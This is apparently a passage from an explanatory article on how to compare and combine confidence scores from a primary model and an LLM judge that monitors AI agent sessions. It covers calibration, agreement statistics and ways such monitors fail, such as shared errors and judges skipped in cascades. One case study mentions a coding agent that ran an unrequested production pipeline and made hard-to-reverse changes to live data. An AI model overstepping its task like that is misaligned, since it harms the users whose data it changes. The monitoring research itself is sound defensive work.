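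For most alerts, the absolute difference between the two scores is a reasonable default measure of similarity, provided that both scores are well calibrated. It is easy to explain and doesn't grow without bound as scores approach 1.

### Agreement over many cases

A gap on one session is hard to interpret without knowing how the two models' scores usually relate. Here are five invented sessions:

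| Session | Primary model | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Each time the primary model's score falls by 0.02, the judge's falls by 0.10. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is therefore 1. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, is also 1. Yet the two models' scores are never within 0.29 of each other. The constant bias, meaning the average of p − q, is 0.46. The mean absolute difference is also 0.46, because the primary model's score is always higher. If each model's score were sometimes higher, the bias could be 0 even when the mean absolute difference was large.

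Medicine has the same problem when a new instrument might replace an old one. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, and the average difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8 litres per minute. The paper proposed reporting limits of agreement, the average difference plus and minus two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of differences if the differences follow a normal distribution. The limits here were −79.7 and 75.5 litres per minute, too wide for clinical use.

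For the five sessions, the limits are 0.21 and 0.71. Real confidence scores often cluster near 1, which can make their differences far from normally distributed. An operator with a few hundred cases can avoid assuming normality by using the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed differences.

Correlation also depends on which cases are in the sample. The two meters' correlation was 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among people with readings above 500. Similarly, two models' scores can correlate highly on a test set of blatant leaks and obviously clean sessions even if the scores barely agree on borderline sessions.

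Bland and Altman advised plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, to show whether the gap changes along the scale. In the five sessions, the gap widens as the scores fall, so subtracting the constant bias of 0.46 would still leave gaps of up to 0.16. Bland and Altman also recommended measuring everything twice with each instrument, because a method whose repeated readings disagree can't agree closely with another method. For language models, this means scoring some sessions twice with each model to see how much of the usual gap is noise.

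The difference between correlation and agreement matters for real judges too. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compares the scores that pairs of judges gave the same outputs. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.895, but Gemini's scores were 0.122 higher on average (the differences had a standard deviation of 0.090). DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but an average difference of only 0.004 (standard deviation 0.120). If the differences are roughly normal, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini would differ by more than 0.1 on about 60% of cases, compared with 40% for the two DeepSeek models. Subtracting the average difference would reduce the 60% to about 27%, so the more correlated pair would agree more often under a fixed tolerance only after this correction.

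*FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, has a similar result. Two judges' scores had correlations of about 0.94, but a Bland-Altman plot showed a stable bias between them.

When choosing a judge, it is easy to overlook a tendency to score higher or lower than another judge. TruLens' *Cross-Model Alignment* documents a tool for deciding whether one judge can replace another. Its sample report calls two Llama models "interchangeable" because their Spearman correlation is 0.92, although one scores 0.11 higher on average. They may well be interchangeable for ranking, but if an alert rule sets a fixed tolerance for the gap between the model's confidence and the judge's, swapping one judge for the other would shift that gap by 0.11 on average.

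Comparing rank agreement with absolute agreement can show why two models' scores differ. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges agreed poorly on some measures, such as how well a model handles irrelevant material. Their rank correlations were nearly as low as their agreement on absolute scores, so differences in how they used the scale couldn't be the main cause. The judges ordered the cases differently, and adjusting the scale can't fix that.

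If a rule compares verdicts or bands instead of numbers, the obvious statistic is the share of cases on which the models match. This share is misleading when most cases belong in one group. Two models that each flag a random 5% of sessions will match on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two models match and p_e is the share on which they would match by luck alone. If the two models match on 95% of sessions, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47, which is much less impressive than 95%. In the five invented sessions, with a threshold of 0.5, the primary model flags all five and the judge flags two. They match on 40%, exactly what chance would produce, so kappa is 0 even though the correlation is 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026)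 warns that raw agreement can make safety judges look much more consistent than they are when one class dominates.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that raw agreement with people's preferences was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all 21 judges they tested on the MT-Bench benchmark. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement was 85% and kappa was 0.51, which would require chance agreement of 69%. If the two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out cases that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, that could account for much of the remaining difference.

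Ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between "low" and "medium" as much as one between "low" and "high". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a weighted version that gives partial credit when the two ratings are close.

### How sixteen models scored the same sessions

The largest comparison of this kind for coding agents is Apollo Research's July 2026 study. Sixteen models graded 2,904 trajectories, the full records of coding sessions, from 1 to 10 for severity. The sessions were real, but an editing model had inserted failures into them, and a filter had removed those that looked implausible. The failures were of five types: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and a broad category of safety and security problems. Each judge was told which type of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted or how severe it was meant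 to be.

The researchers compared the scores with reference scores from a longer process, in which several models that were told about the inserted failure graded each session and corrected the grades. They refined this process until its scores matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. The study therefore measures agreement with other language models, so a judge that shares their biases will look better than it should. Apollo calls this circularity the study's most important caveat.

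Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation with the reference, 0.90. GPT-5.5 ranked sessions slightly less well, but its scores were just as close to the reference, with a mean absolute error of 0.90 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score harshly, while Claude models tended to score low. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 usually gave higher scores than the other judges, but their average scores were no higher than the reference. A model could be too harsh on minor problems and too lenient on serious ones. A single judge's mean absolute error also varied by up to about 0.9 points between failure modes.

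Two sessions show how much the models' scores could differ. In one, a programmer asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The other is the session with the website token that was public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
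| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same pair of scores, 2 and 7, to both sessions. GPT-5.5 was close to the reference on the production run, and Sonnet 4.6 matched it on the token session. An operator can't tell from a gap of 5 which model to believe. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave identical scores on each session, but both were 3 points too low on the production run.

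These numbers are severity scores, not confidence scores. Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation in the production run but still gave it a 2 because it considered the harm trivial. A gap between two severity scores can combine disagreement about what happened with disagreement about how much it matters, and the study doesn't show whether the same models would be harsh or lenient when giving probabilities. But a consistent bias affects a fixed tolerance in the same way whether the scores measure severity or confidence.

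Suppose the differences between two models' probabilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.20, about 5% of cases exceed it. If the judge's scores then drop by 0.15 on every case, about 31% exceed it, even though only the judge's overall level has changed. The drop also makes it harder to detect cases where the judge is the more confident model. Its score is now 0.15 below the primary model's on average, so it has to rise by 0.35 relative to the primary model's score to exceed it by 0.20.

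Averaging the scores of different models can cancel some of this bias. Apollo found that this worked better than averaging repeated scores from one model, especially when the models came from different companies. The averaged scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a mean absolute error of 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best trio, with an error of 0.82. Apollo chose these combinations using the same data it tested them on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new sessions. Reasoning before answering improved the small models but made little difference to the best models.

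Models from the same family also tended to make similar errors, with correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. The rank correlation between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than any model's rank correlation with the reference. A small gap between two such models' confidence scores may therefore come from shared errors.

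### Putting both scores on a common scale

The simplest correction is to subtract a model's average offset from human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this on 977 Brazilian practice essays, which 12 models scored from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. The typical error (root mean square) was 191 points before correction. Subtracting each model's offset reduced it to 167 points when the offset was estimated from 10 human-scored essays, and to 160 with 100 essays. Most of the error remained because the models and the human graders disagreed about individual essays.

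An offset may also change along the scale. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli's models became harsher relative to human graders as the essays got better, but one set showed no such trend and another showed the reverse. An offset also may not carry over to a new task or model version. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and one of the harshest on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

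Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, can stretch a scale as well as shift it. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

p̂ = 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)),

where s is the raw score and A and B come from cases with known answers. Suppose s is the primary model's log-odds and the fit gives A = −0.5 and B = 0.4. A raw probability of 0.99 becomes 0.87, and 0.90 becomes 0.67. If the judge's 0.90 is already well calibrated, the pair 0.99 and 0.90 becomes 0.87 and 0.90, so the judge turns out to be the more confident of the two.

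Isotonic recalibration chooses the never-decreasing function f, of any shape, that minimizes Σ(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))², where Sᵢ is a score and Yᵢ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose an operator has 50 labelled claims at each of three scores. Half of those scored 0.6 are true, 40% of those scored 0.7 and 70% of those scored 0.8. Because the claims scored 0.7 are true less often than those scored 0.6, the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.45, while 0.8 becomes 0.70. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this keeps the average recalibrated score over the labelled claims exactly equal to the share that are true, but it also removes the model's distinction between 0.6 and 0.7.

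Isotonic recalibration is flexible enough to also fit chance patterns in the labelled data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that it overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, and that logistic recalibration, which has only two parameters, was the most robust default. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward doctors' diagnoses to correct three judges that were stricter than the experts. The correction removed the average offset and brought the judges' scores much closer together. It also compressed the range, because it raised all the scores and none could exceed 5, so some of the apparent agreement may be due to the scores having less room to differ.

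Both methods require labels for the exact claim that the alert concerns, and if the event is rare, the operator must label many sessions to find enough examples. If 2% of sessions contain a leak, finding 50 leaks takes about 2,500 randomly chosen sessions. Labelling mainly suspicious sessions requires fewer labels, but the fitted probabilities will then be too high unless the operator corrects for the selection.

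The choice of label matters too. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant acceptable. Workers accepted 61.1% of responses, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% with the same threshold. Adjusting the judges to predict the average rating, then applying the threshold, still left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share accepted. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. This suggests that an operator can use labelled sessions to convert each model's severity scores separately into the probability that a human reviewer would rate the severity at 7 or more, then compare those probabilities instead of the scores divided by 10.

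Percentile matching maps a score to the value at the same percentile of another distribution. Subasic and colleagues write it as g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J is the cumulative distribution of the judge's scores and F_H is that of the human scores. They tested 17 ways to correct judges' ratings on five-point scales, and percentile matching ranked first overall, with a median error 31% below that of the raw scores. After 200 labelled examples, the methods that learned gradually typically had an error only 5% to 6% above their lowest. Sunkavalli got a much worse result with 100 labelled essays, where percentile matching left an error of 178 points, against 160 for subtracting the offset. The scales probably explain much of the difference, since 100 examples can describe a distribution over five ratings far better than one over a 1,000-point range. Confidence scores with many possible values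 are more like the essay scores.

Matching scores to yes-or-no labels doesn't produce useful probabilities. If 2% of sessions contain leaks, the method turns the top 2% of scores into 1 and the rest into 0. An operator can instead match the judge's scores to the primary model's, which needs no labels, only a history of both models scoring the same sessions. The matched scores have the same miscalibration as the primary model's, so they can show that one model's confidence is unusually low, but not how likely a leak is.

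None of these methods gives a model new information. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Lyu and Thompson removed nearly all of their judges' average bias, but even the best corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

Even after perfect recalibration, a weak judge can make the gap between the two scores misleading. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a leak and the judge can't tell which ones. Its calibrated score is then 0.02 for every session. If the primary model reports a leak with confidence 0.90, the gap is 0.88, which looks like strong disagreement even though the judge has no evidence either way. Before using the gap, an operator should check that the judge's recalibrated scores vary between sessions and that sessions with higher scores contain leaks more often.

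## When agreement should raise an alert and when disagreement should

Even when two scores are good probabilities of the same claim, the operator must decide whether a small or large gap between them should raise an alert. In the detection setting, the system should alert when both models are confident that the event occurred, because the second model's agreement makes the report more credible. In the answer setting, it should alert on disagreement, when the primary model is confident in its answer and the judge is not.

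### Four combinations of scores

Each score can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The scores refer to the claim "a password leaked" under the first rule and "this answer is correct" under the second.

| Primary model | Judge | Alert on agreement (detection) | Alert on disagreement (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Alert | No alert |
| High | Low | No alert, though the leak may be real | Alert |
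| Low | High | No alert, though the primary model may have missed a leak | No alert, and the answer may well be right |
| Low | Low | No alert, as in most sessions | No alert, though the answer is probably wrong |

A rule that alerts only when both models are confident of a leak raises no alert when only one is. That model is usually wrong, but some of these sessions contain real leaks that only one of the models can detect. These sessions may not justify waking anyone up, but they could be queued for someone to read later.

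A rule that alerts only when the two models disagree misses answers in which both have low confidence. An operator can fix this by alerting whenever the judge's score is low, regardless of the primary model's score. The primary model's score still helps reviewers decide what to check first, since people are probably more likely to act on an answer given with high confidence.

The direction of the gap matters too. If the primary model gives its answer p = 0.3 and the judge gives it q = 0.9, the absolute gap is 0.6, as it would be if the scores were swapped. A rule based on |p − q| would raise an alert in both cases, while a rule based on p − q raises one only when the primary model is more confident.

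### Combining the scores into one probability

Whether a score is high or low depends on the base rate. If 1% of sessions contain a leak, a score of 0.2 is high, because it is 20 times the base rate. There is an exact way to account for this if both scores are calibrated and independent given the truth. Independent here means that among sessions with a leak, one model's score doesn't help predict the other's, and the same holds among clean sessions.

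The derivation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Before either model reads a session, the odds of a leak are b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that is 1/99. The primary model's evidence changes the odds to p/(1 − p), so it multiplies them by

[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)].

The judge's factor is the same with q in place of p. Under independence, both factors apply to the starting odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives

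log-odds of a leak = log-odds of p + log-odds of q − log-odds of b.

The formula subtracts the base rate's log-odds because each score already includes the base rate, and adding the scores would otherwise count it twice.

If both scores are 0.2, each corresponds to odds of 1/4. The combined odds are then 1/4 × 1/4 × 99, or about 6.2, which gives an 86% probability of a leak. The table compares this pair with two others, all at a base rate of 1%.

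| Primary model | Judge | Gap | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 95% |

Two of the pairs have no gap, yet a leak is very likely for one and very unlikely for the other. The pair with the large gap has the highest probability of a leak. The judge's score of 0.02 is twice the base rate, so it slightly strengthens the case for a leak even though it is low. It would have to be about 0.001 to bring the probability down to 50%.

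The formula also correctly handles the uninformative judge described earlier, which gives every session the base rate of 0.02. The judge's log-odds equal the base rate's, so the two cancel and the primary model's 0.90 stays at 0.90.

Agreement can be just as misleading about answers. Suppose the primary model gets 80% of its answers right, and both models assign a particular answer a confidence of 0.6. The combined odds that it is correct are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The scores are identical and above 0.5, but the answer is probably wrong because both scores are well below the primary model's 80% accuracy.

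So the gap alone can't decide whether to alert. The rule also needs the levels of the two scores and the base rate.

The result is sensitive to miscalibrated scores. If only 5% of the sessions that the judge scores 0.2 contain leaks, the probability of a leak given two scores of 0.2 falls from 86% to 57%. The error can be larger if the two scores aren't independent. If the judge sees the primary model's score and repeats it, the second 0.2 adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 20%.

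### Counting the alerts

Many systems reduce each score to a yes or no before combining them. Suppose a system checks 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of which contain a leak, and each model flags 90% of the leaky sessions and 5% of the clean ones, the rates from the earlier METR example. If the models' mistakes are independent within each group, both models flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the leaky sessions and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the clean ones.

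| Rule | Alerts per day | Leaks found | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model flags the session | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Both models flag it | About 106 | 81 | 77% |
| Either model flags it | About 1,064 | 99 | 9% |
| The two verdicts match | About 9,042 | 82 | 0.9% |

Requiring both models to flag a session cuts the false alarms from 495 to about 25 but misses nine more leaks. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If both models flagged exactly the same clean sessions, all 495 false alarms would remain.

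Requiring both flags also takes fewer judge calls, since the judge reads only the 585 sessions the primary model flagged instead of the 9,415 it passed as clean.

An operator could handle sessions flagged by only one model separately. There are about 958 of these a day, and 18 of them contain a leak, so a reviewer would read about 53 sessions for each leak found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed leak would do.

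People who screen research papers for literature reviews face the same choice. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes earlier work by Thode and colleagues, who kept a paper if any of several language models voted to include it. This rule found more of the relevant papers but also kept more irrelevant ones. The models in the 2026 study often agreed with each other but were not very accurate, so combining their decisions offered little benefit.

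The last row of the table is for a system that alerts whenever the two models' verdicts match. Most of its alerts are on sessions that neither model flags, and its alerts overall are correct slightly less often than alerts on random sessions would be. Of the sessions on which the verdicts differ, 1.9% contain a leak.

This may be why searches of research papers and patents found no system that raises an alert specifically because two confidence scores are similar, and no direct test of such a rule. The closest published designs also check what the models agree about.

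### Disagreement between medical models

Before language models were commonly used as judges, researchers had compared models to find doubtful predictions. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) studied the GRACE score, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. They built an alternative risk model from summary statistics of the same data and ranked patients by how much the two models disagreed.

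For the 1% of patients with the most disagreement, the GRACE score underestimated the risk of death. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes its performance on these patients as "close to random guessing". When the researchers split the patients into two halves by disagreement, accuracy differed only modestly between the halves. Their measure also took the base rate into account, so when only 1% of patients had the outcome, it tended to rate predictions of high risk as the least reliable.

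A more recent system from Stanford monitors a commercial program that reports whether a head CT scan shows bleeding. The program outputs only a yes or a no, so there is no confidence score to compare. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five image-recognition networks to do the same job. The number that agree with the program determines how much confidence a radiologist should have in its report, compared with the program's usual accuracy:

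| Networks that agree | Program reports bleeding | Program reports no bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

A report of bleeding is considered doubtful if at least three of the five networks disagree with it, but a report of no bleeding is considered doubtful only if all five disagree. The researchers chose these thresholds using radiologists' feedback and the program's accuracy at each level of agreement.

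They tested the system on 2,919 scans, and the program was wrong much less often when all five networks agreed with it:

| Program's report | Wrong when all five agree | Wrong when at least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 21 of 653 (3%) | 39 of 190 (21%) |
| No bleeding | 117 of 964 (12%) | 415 of 1,112 (37%) |

These error rates apply to a collection in which 45% of scans showed bleeding. If only 5% did, and the program and the networks behaved as before on each kind of scan, a report of bleeding that all five networks supported would be wrong about 34% of the time. A unanimous report of no bleeding would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

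The base rate also changes which alerts are worth a radiologist's time. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans so that 5% showed bleeding, then calculated what would happen if radiologists reread every case marked "decreased confidence" and always got it right. For reports of bleeding, accuracy improved by 38% relative to the program alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. For reports of no bleeding, it improved by only 0.41%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. When 30% of scans showed bleeding, rereading was worthwhile for both kinds of report.

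Agreement was unanimous on 138 of the program's 592 mistakes, so these went undetected. In most of these scans, the bleeding was extremely faint or something else looked very much like it. The system would have advised radiologists to be more confident in these reports.

Five networks give more levels of agreement than two yes-or-no verdicts. Error detection generally improved as the researchers added networks, and four or five worked well. A single judge's confidence score could also provide intermediate levels, but only if the score is informative.

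The study later appeared in npj Digital Medicine. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* compares the system to a real-time second opinion. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their medical AI after release.

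### Letting the more confident model win

When two models reach different conclusions, a system can use the difference in their confidence to choose between them. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, does this for rotating machinery. A simple statistical classifier uses vibration measurements to identify one of six faults or a healthy machine. A language model that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then examines charts of the same measurements and gives its own diagnosis. The system recalibrates both confidence scores and applies these rules:

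- If the diagnoses match and the higher confidence is at least θ, the system accepts the diagnosis with that higher confidence.
- If the diagnoses differ, the system accepts the language model's diagnosis only if its confidence is at least θ and exceeds the classifier's by at least Δ.
- In all other cases, the system asks for manual review or more data.

Wu gives no values for θ and Δ, so this example uses 0.8 and 0.3. In one of the paper's cases, the classifier diagnosed a gear fault with 0.466 confidence and the language model diagnosed looseness with 0.85. The difference is 0.384, so the system would accept looseness, which was correct. If the classifier's confidence had been 0.6, the difference would have been 0.25 and the case would have gone to a person. Under these rules, the system never accepts the classifier's diagnosis over the language model's, however confident the classifier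 is.

When the model and the judge give different answers, their confidence scores refer to different claims, so a small difference between the scores doesn't mean agreement. Wu's system avoids this confusion by checking whether the diagnoses match before it compares the scores.

The rule for matching diagnoses is weaker, because it ignores the lower score. If both models diagnose looseness, one with confidence 0.9 and the other with 0.3, the system accepts the diagnosis with confidence 0.9. Not adding the log-odds is sensible, though, because the language model sees the classifier's diagnosis and confidence before it gives its own, so adding them would count some of the evidence twice.

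The full system was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the classifier alone and 79.3% for a neural network. Wu didn't compare it with the language model alone, so the improvement may come mostly from adding a much better model rather than from the conflict rule. The paper also describes its data as real signals in one place and as simulated in another, so it's unclear how well the system would work in a factory.

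A similar idea didn't work well in *AskALCF* (2026), a support assistant for users of high-performance computers. A fixed set of rules and a judge model each decide what went wrong in an exchange with a user, for example whether the model or the user's prompt was at fault. They disagreed on 354 of 2,169 exchanges. The developers tried letting the judge overrule the rules when its confidence was high enough, but its confidence reflected the type and amount of evidence rather than the probability that its verdict was right, and was often highest when the two already agreed. The judge can now overrule the rules only in seven specified situations.

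The recalibration in Wu's system might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this. An operator should check confidence on cases where the two models disagree before using it to settle conflicts, because a judge's confidence can look good overall if both models are right on most cases.

### Averaging the scores

A weighted average is an easy way to combine two scores, but it always lies between them, so it can't reflect how two scores corroborate each other. For example, if the base rate of leaks is 1% and both scores are 0.2, the average is 0.2, but the probability of a leak would be 86% if the scores came from independent evidence.

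Ali, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration*, use an average as a fallback when looking for attacks on cloud computers. Their system monitors network traffic, activity on individual machines, and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Each layer has its own thresholds. An event goes through up to four steps:

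1. A classifier labels the event as an attack or harmless. If its confidence reaches the layer's threshold, its label is final.
2. Otherwise, the system compares the event with a database of past attacks and reports an attack if it finds a close match.
3. If there is no match, a language model examines the event. The system reports an attack if the language model does so with enough confidence.
4. If the language model suspects an attack but its confidence is too low, the system computes 0.2 × the classifier's confidence + 0.8 × the language model's confidence. It reports an attack if the result reaches the threshold from step 3.

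Events that remain unresolved go to a file for an analyst to review.

In a test on 15,000 events, the classifier was uncertain about 1,109. The language model labelled 561 of these as attacks, each time with high enough confidence that the system never used the average. The system's 85% precision and 85% recall are therefore no evidence for or against averaging.

The thresholds make the average unlikely to matter much. On the hypervisor layer, an event leaves step 1 only if the classifier's confidence is below 0.87, and it reaches step 4 only if the language model's confidence is below 0.89. Any average of the two is then below 0.89, the threshold for reporting an attack at step 4, so that step can never report one. On the network layer, step 4 can report an attack only if the language model's confidence is between 0.66 and 0.69.

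The average may also mix scores for different claims. Ali and colleagues describe the classifier's confidence as the probability that an event is malicious or benign. If this means the probability of the label the classifier chose, the system would need to convert it to the probability that the event is malicious before averaging.

### Replacing one score with another

Some systems obtain a second score without comparing it with the first. Intuit's *Multi-tiered hierarchical language model judging system for efficient and accurate model evaluation*, a US patent from June 2026, describes up to three judges that check another model's answer. The first is a small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters in one version, and its score is based on how well it predicts the words of the answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the system shows the user the answer and the score. Otherwise, a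 larger model scores the answer, and if that score is also too low, a reasoning model can take over.

This design uses less compute because the larger models process only the difficult cases. But if the small judge gives a wrong answer a high score, the larger judge never evaluates it and can't give the low score that would trigger an alert on disagreement. The larger judge may also receive the small judge's score, which makes its own score less independent.

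The JEV system from Li and colleagues has the same limitation. JEV's verdict is final if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise a stronger judge's verdict replaces it. Any error that JEV makes with high confidence therefore stays in the results. Li and colleagues chose this design over combining the scores because combining them would mean paying to run every judge on every item.

An operator could send a small random sample of the confident cases to the stronger judge as well. This would catch only a few of these errors, but it would show how often the stronger judge disagrees with verdicts that the system normally accepts.

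### Using disagreement to check the whole system

Disagreement can also show whether a detection system is working properly. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, uses a language model to look for threats in about 10,000 customer calls a day. *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes how the model gives each call a threat score from 0 to 100, which the system converts to one of five bands from "very low" to "very high". Analysts usually review only the calls in the top two bands.

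Other language models then judge a sample of the calls without seeing the original score or each other's verdicts. Each judge must first quote the passages that suggest a threat, then choose a band using only those passages. The evaluation plan oversamples calls within five points of the cutoffs for the top bands and calls on which the model and a judge disagree substantially. The company uses the agreement figures to find weaknesses in the detection system, not to decide whether analysts hear about a particular call.

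Hiding the score should make the judges more independent, but the comparison uses judges that read summaries of the calls. If a summary leaves out a threat, a judge may give the call a low band. If the original model also missed the threat, it and the judge will agree.

Presto reports 87.1% agreement between the model's bands and judges that read threat-focused summaries. However, its results use "simulated but representative values", so this figure doesn't show how well the system works.

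Even without an answer key, the rate at which two models disagree on a batch of questions limits how accurate they can both be, because two different answers can't both be right. If they disagree on 30% of a day's questions, their accuracies add up to at most 170%, so at least one of them is right no more than 85% of the time.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses a more detailed version of this reasoning to raise an alarm about judges. The method counts each combination of verdicts that two judges give over a test, then checks whether those counts are logically possible if both judges meet a minimum standard. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders compared answers from two models, and the standard was to match expert opinion at least half the time. Both fell short on some kinds of comparison. GPT-4 matched the experts on only 14% of the pairs the experts called a tie, and the human graders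 matched them on 25% of the pairs where the experts preferred the first model. The alarm shows that at least one judge is below the standard, but it doesn't identify which one or which verdicts are wrong.

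## How well disagreement between models identifies wrong answers

Two models can disagree by giving different answers to a question, assigning different probabilities to the words of a single answer, or expressing different confidence that the answer is correct. Most experiments on catching wrong answers have compared answers or word probabilities, so their results apply only indirectly to a score gap, which is a difference in confidence.

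### Scoring the primary model's words with the judge

Gorbett and Jana use a judge that writes nothing. It reads the question and the primary model's answer once, and this produces a probability for every token of the answer. If the answer has T tokens and the judge gives token t a probability of pₜ, given everything before it, the cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ).

CMP is 1 if the judge gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by the probability the judge gives that token.

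The same reading also gives the cross-model entropy, which averages how spread out the judge's probabilities are at each position:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v),

where v runs over every token the judge could have expected there.

Suppose the answer "1942" consists of the tokens "19" and "42", and the judge assigns "19" a probability of 1. If the judge has learned when the United States entered the war, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to "41" and 0.05 each to "42" and "45". If it hasn't, it might assign 0.1 to each of ten years.

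| Judge | Answer it reads | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the year | 1941 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Knows the year | 1942 | 4.47 | 0.20 |
| Doesn't know the year | 1942 | 3.16 | 1.15 |

CMP separates the right year from the wrong one if the judge gives the right year a higher probability. CME is the same for both years because it depends on the judge's options at each position, not on which one the primary model chose. It measures the judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement, so it can be low when the judge puts nearly all its probability on a different answer. CME helps identify wrong answers if it tends to be higher on the questions that the primary model gets wrong.

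Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models from five families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They used up to 2,000 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions, with and without a supporting text). They formed 14 or 15 pairs of models per dataset, and in every pair the judge was at least as accurate as the primary model.

On MMLU, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the primary model's own probabilities. CMP scored higher for 12 of the 15 model pairs. The largest gain came when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, with an AUROC of 0.90 for CMP and 0.50, or chance level, for the primary model's entropy.

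CMP's advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. On GSM8K, the averages were 0.62 for CMP and 0.58 for the primary model's entropy. On TriviaQA without a supporting text, the primary model's entropy was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75 for CMP.

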